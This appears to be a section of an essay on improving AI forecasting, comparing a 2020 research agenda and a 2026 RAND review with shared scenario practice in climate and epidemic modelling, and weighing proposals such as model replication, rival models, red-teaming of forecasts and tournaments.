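The experts badly wanted to know which scenarios were likely but doubted that anyone could find out. They thought scenario analysis was easy to do but only of average importance. These views are consistent, since running a scenario workshop is much easier than showing that its results are any good.

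Most of the scores come from fewer than ten people, so small differences between them mean nothing. Nine experts rated the importance of scenario analysis, with a standard deviation of 1.12 and so a standard error of about 0.37 (1.12/√9), which makes its score indistinguishable from the average. The score for validating forecasts is about three standard errors above the average for questions, so the evidence that it is a priority is much stronger. Practitioners also seem to have been over-represented among the respondents.

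Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the scores to suggest research. In one proposed study, several groups of doctoral students would use the same scenario method on subjects such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, looking only one or two years ahead. The organisers would record exactly how they ran each session, then look for ways to improve the method. In another, researchers would present the same forecast through different kinds of scenario and measure how people's responses depend on what they already know and what they think the presenter wants. Both studies would be cheap and would address the lack of evidence that scenario exercises work.

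The 2020 agenda also shows how small the field was. Its main advice on scenarios was to develop techniques that its own lead author had designed. According to a footnote, researchers were sharing significant work on possible routes to advanced AI only through platforms such as Google Docs, where outsiders had little chance to check it. The agenda also warned beginners against surveying AI experts, because there were few of them and badly run surveys might discourage them from taking part again.

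### RAND's diagnosis six years later

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues found that the best-known forecasting models still came from single teams or individuals. Biological Anchors had attracted thoughtful criticism, but nobody had systematically tried to reproduce such models, check them for coding errors or build serious competitors. They also said the field might be in what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, more data alone would not settle the disputes.

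The review's main proposals for improving forecasts are to:

- replicate influential models and find out which inputs matter most
- build rival models with different structural assumptions
- appoint red teams, groups whose job is to find the conditions in which a forecast fails
- keep a shared record of the assumptions behind each model
- hold tournaments on AI milestones between six and 24 months away.

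Sarma and colleagues say that their review is not systematic. They relied on their own knowledge of a literature that lies mostly outside indexed journals. They also disclose that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the text from a researcher's outlines between October and December 2025. The human team corrected invented references, outdated facts and confused concepts, and each co-author checked every reference at the end.

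Some mistakes remained. The discussion of calibration quotes Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from everyone else's, without mentioning the spreadsheet error behind it. Another passage refers to "Hypermind superforecasters", although Jacob Steinhardt had compared superforecasters with a separate group on Hypermind. Human authors make mistakes like these too, and neither undermines the recommendations. But the first is a good argument for a shared record, which could list corrections beside the original findings.

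### What has been tried

Researchers have since done some of what the 2020 agenda recommended. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared experts with skilled forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same panel year after year. Epoch AI publishes data on computing power and costs, and in 2023 it reviewed the literature on AI timelines.

The agenda seems to deserve little credit for this. Sarma and colleagues repeat its call to validate forecasts, but their chapter of proposals does not list the agenda among its references. They also write that a more systematic literature review would be valuable, six years after Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave literature reviews the highest priority.

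The AI Scenarios Network, founded by Convergence Analysis, has let teams such as the Centre for Future Generations discuss their drafts with one another. This can help them catch a weak step in a scenario before publication. To make the finished scenarios comparable, the teams would also have to agree on definitions or inputs.

The lack of common definitions causes real confusion. Three scenario and forecasting teams all use AI's contribution to AI research as a milestone, but each measures it differently. A simple rule makes the milestones roughly comparable. If AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, and researchers move to the remaining work, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*):

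| Source | Milestone | Share of work AI does | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | AI makes algorithm research 50% faster | one-third | 1.5 times |
| Sarma and colleagues | AI automates more than half of AI research | one-half | 2 times |
| Centre for Future Generations | AI makes the whole research process at least three times faster | two-thirds | 3 times |

The rule doesn't account for chip shortages, and the AI 2027 figure covers only algorithms. Even so, three people who predict different dates for when "AI will be automating AI research" may agree completely about the speed of progress and only define the phrase differently. The network could quickly remove this confusion by adopting one definition.

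### How climate researchers share scenarios

Climate research has the most developed system of shared scenarios. Economists and energy modellers used to project emissions first, climate modellers calculated the warming, and only then could other teams study the effects on crops or coastlines. By then the emissions scenarios were often years old. In 2006 the IPCC decided to stop commissioning scenarios and leave the job to researchers, who reorganised it so that teams could work in parallel.

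Climate researchers first chose four Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. The number in each name, from RCP2.6 to RCP8.5, is roughly how much more energy the planet would trap in 2100 than in pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. Each pathway comes with figures for greenhouse gases over the century, so every climate model can start from the same data. Modelling groups around the world then ran the pathways in their models as part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which has set common experiments since the 1990s and publishes the results in a standard format.

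Meanwhile, other teams wrote five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe how population, income, education and technology might develop if governments adopted no new climate policies. One describes a turn towards sustainability, another a world of rival regions, and a third rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Researchers can combine the two sets. For example, a team studying floods can hold warming constant and compare the damage in a rich, well-governed society with the damage in a poor one.

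An invented example shows why common inputs are useful. Two climate models give these figures for warming by 2100:

| | Medium pathway | High pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.4°C | 4.0°C |
| Model B | 3.0°C | 5.0°C |

If the first team had published only its medium result and the second only its high one, readers would see a gap of 2.6°C and be unable to tell what caused it. With the full table, they can separate the causes. Moving from the medium pathway to the high one adds 1.6°C in Model A, and switching from Model A to Model B adds 0.6°C on the medium pathway. The remaining 0.4°C comes from Model B's stronger response to the additional gases.

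AI modellers have compared models using shared inputs once, on a small scale. Tom Davidson ran his takeoff model with Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computing power needed for advanced AI, and showed that the ten-year gap between their dates came from the models' equations. Researchers would need an agreed set of inputs, such as growth in spending, chip prices and software efficiency, to repeat the comparison with other models.

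AI scenario writers have borrowed from climate research more loosely. The Centre for Future Generations says the socioeconomic pathways reminded it to place AI within wider patterns of inequality and government capacity. Virmajoki and Laakkonen's proposal to "inject" AI scenarios into separate social scenarios is closer to the design of the climate scenarios.

Running models on common inputs shows where they disagree, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the disagreement. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC still gave that range as likely in 2013. It narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C in 2021, mainly by combining temperature records, evidence from ancient climates and a better understanding of physical processes. The latest generation of climate models disagreed with each other more than the previous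 one had.

### How the highest pathway became the expected one

The shared pathways also produced a lasting misunderstanding about RCP8.5. This scenario described a future with about 12 billion people, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios published by then, and it was not presented as a forecast.

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so people began to treat it as the future that would follow if governments did nothing more. Climate modellers had a good technical reason to run it often, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Researchers studying crops, floods or disease then used the available results. By the time their findings reached newspapers, this extreme scenario was often described as "business as usual".

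In a 2020 article in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting RCP8.5 that way. They wrote that reaching it would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, more than some estimates of all recoverable coal. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in another journal that total emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 closely, which made it useful for planning up to 2050. That is a reasonable defence of using it over a few decades, but the dispute was mostly about 2100.

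The pathways came without probabilities, and many readers judged how likely RCP8.5 was by how often they saw it. Something similar could easily happen to a shared set of AI scenarios. Journalists would find the fastest takeoff the most interesting, safety researchers would have good reasons to study it most, and officials might conclude from the attention that experts expected it. Publishing a rough likelihood and a confidence level with each scenario would help, as would requiring any study that uses the fastest scenario to also report results for a slower one.

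### What AI researchers cannot copy

Climate models all build on the same physics. Scientists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and every serious model has to account for where the energy goes. No comparable theory links computing power to what AI can do in the world. Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as developers add computing power and data, but they don't predict when it will be able to run a laboratory. AI forecasters still disagree about whether the present approach can reach AGI, which is a more basic dispute than the one among climate modellers over the size of an effect.

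Good data are also harder to get for AI. Thermometer records of global temperature go back to about 1850, and a degree meant the same then as it does now, whereas AI tests become less useful as models improve. According to Sarma and colleagues, the MMLU exam was supposed to stay difficult. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, but GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models score so close together that the test barely separates them. Sarma and colleagues suggested FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as a longer-lasting alternative. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier saturated, about 14 months after its launch. A forecaster who wants to follow one trend for ten years has to join several short series that may not measure the same thing.

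Governments have paid for weather stations, satellites and climate modelling centres for decades, whereas AI forecasting depends heavily on a few donors. Companies also hold much of the best evidence on AI, including how much of their research they have already automated with AI, and they can influence public measurements. OpenAI funded the maths benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not know this at the time.

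Epidemic modelling may be a better guide, because it also deals with fast change and surprises. In December 2020 American researchers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which gave several teams the same assumptions about matters such as vaccination and asked them to project cases and deaths months ahead. Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023) found that the assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant invalidated them. While the assumptions held, the models' combined projections were more reliable than any single model's.

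An AI version could likewise replace its scenarios every six months. A surprisingly capable model would make an AI scenario outdated, as a new variant made the epidemic scenarios outdated. But the hub had one big advantage, a steady supply of new data on infections and deaths to score each projection against.

### Does organising a field close it?

Shared scenarios can spread one group's blind spots to everyone. Suppose each of ten teams has a 50% chance of overlooking some important future. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If they all use one list of scenarios, the chance is 50%. Real teams are never fully independent, because they read the same essays and consult the same advisers, so sharing a list adds less risk than this example suggests. Organisers could reduce the added risk by asking every team to run the common scenarios and add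 one of its own.

A shared forecast can also change the future it describes. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less self-fulfilling, since any company that fell behind that pace would lose ground to competitors. That coordination was useful for chipmakers, but an official scenario in which two countries race to build superintelligence might coordinate governments in a much more dangerous way.

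Other critics believe that the field is already too organised, and in the wrong way. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged several groups into one "epistemic community", whose members share values as well as ways of producing knowledge. In their account, four of its activities reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, follow the forums, take a job at an AI company, and spend their spare time reading research papers posted to the same forums. Funding also strengthened the community, especially grants in 2022 from the Future Fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that has since gone bankrupt.

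If they are right, more training and more posts could make the work less rigorous, because newcomers would learn the community's assumptions along with its methods. The description of the career path is convincing, although the student is hypothetical. But the study aims to describe one community in depth and deliberately leaves out parallel ones, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than, say, economics. It appeared in a strongly critical special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a claim from the issue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science, which would mean that established disciplines can be closed too.

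The people the paper describes don't seem to have responded to it much. When someone shared its opening on the forum LessWrong, a commenter complained that it was hard to read and never stated its main point, but this doesn't rebut its argument. Some indirect evidence does count against the paper. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Sarma and colleagues likewise observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. These disagreements are evidence against simple groupthink, but people can disagree about timelines and still share the belief that timelines are the right thing to study.

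Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that researchers who built their own intellectual world left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. Field-building that only enlarged this world would make the problem worse. A useful check would be the share of replications and reviews assigned to people with no earlier ties to the organisation under review.

### Which proposals have worked elsewhere?

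Replication has the best record. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology studies; 97% of the original results had been statistically significant, but only 36% of the repeated ones were. Forecasting models are not experiments, but outsiders could still find mistakes in them, such as the coding error in the AI 2027 timelines model. The proposal to replicate them would succeed if outside teams rebuilt the three or four most influential AI forecasting models from their written descriptions, and either came within a year of the published median dates or explained the difference.

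The case for rival models is nearly as good. The epidemic hub found that combining models made projections more reliable, and the average of many climate models usually matches the observed climate better than most of the individual models do. The benefit shrinks when the models share assumptions, so ten variations on Biological Anchors would be worth much less than two models with different structures. To test for success, researchers could take any two models with different median dates and try to work out how many years of the gap come from the inputs and how many from the equations, as in the climate example.

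A shared record of assumptions takes few resources and makes the first two proposals easier to carry out. Climate researchers have used their common pathways in well over a thousand studies, although the history of RCP8.5 shows that users also need to see the warnings attached to them. Two good measures of the record's success would be the share of new AI scenarios that use the listed definitions or include a note of any departures, and how often new publications repeat findings that the record marks as corrected.

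Red teams have weaker support. Sarma and colleagues write that red teams have proved valuable in intelligence analysis and cite, among other sources, a CIA handbook, but a handbook explains how to use a technique without testing whether it works. In one encouraging case, the blogger titotal acted as an unpaid red team for the AI 2027 forecasts, and the authors made changes in response. A formal red team should write down its objections before the modellers respond. It achieves very little if the modellers only acknowledge its comments without changing the published dates, ranges or arguments.

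Of the proposals, tournaments have the clearest gap between what the evidence supports and what people hope for. The US government's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that do much better than a simple baseline. Sarma and colleagues would like to use such scores to weight long-term forecasts, but they admit that how to do so is an open problem. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk, which is discouraging. A fair test would weight forecasters by their first-year scores, then check whether the weighted forecast beats the plain median in the second year. If it did, planners could rely on weighted forecasts for the next year or two, but still not for forecasts as distant as 2040.

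### Is there enough time?

Climate researchers began redesigning their scenarios in 2006 and published the full set of socioeconomic pathways in 2017. An AI project that started now and took as long would finish in 2037. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest timelines most of their own proposals will not matter, because events would overtake them. They still recommend going ahead, because building something unnecessary would do far less harm than neglecting something essential.

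The chance that a reform will come too late lowers its value but rarely removes it. If a project takes three years and transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving first, the project keeps about 70% of its expected value. It matters more what else the same people could be doing. Few researchers can build a takeoff model, and committee work takes time they could use to build or check one.

That favours starting with the quickest reforms. A few people could compile the assumptions of the main models within weeks, and an outside team could probably replicate one model in several months. A tournament on six-month milestones would produce its first scores within a year. Doctoral programmes and permanent university posts would take much longer, since a student who starts in 2026 may not finish until after 2030. These programmes and posts would help little in the fastest scenarios, but in the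 slower ones the field would still need people to check its models long after the current grants run out.
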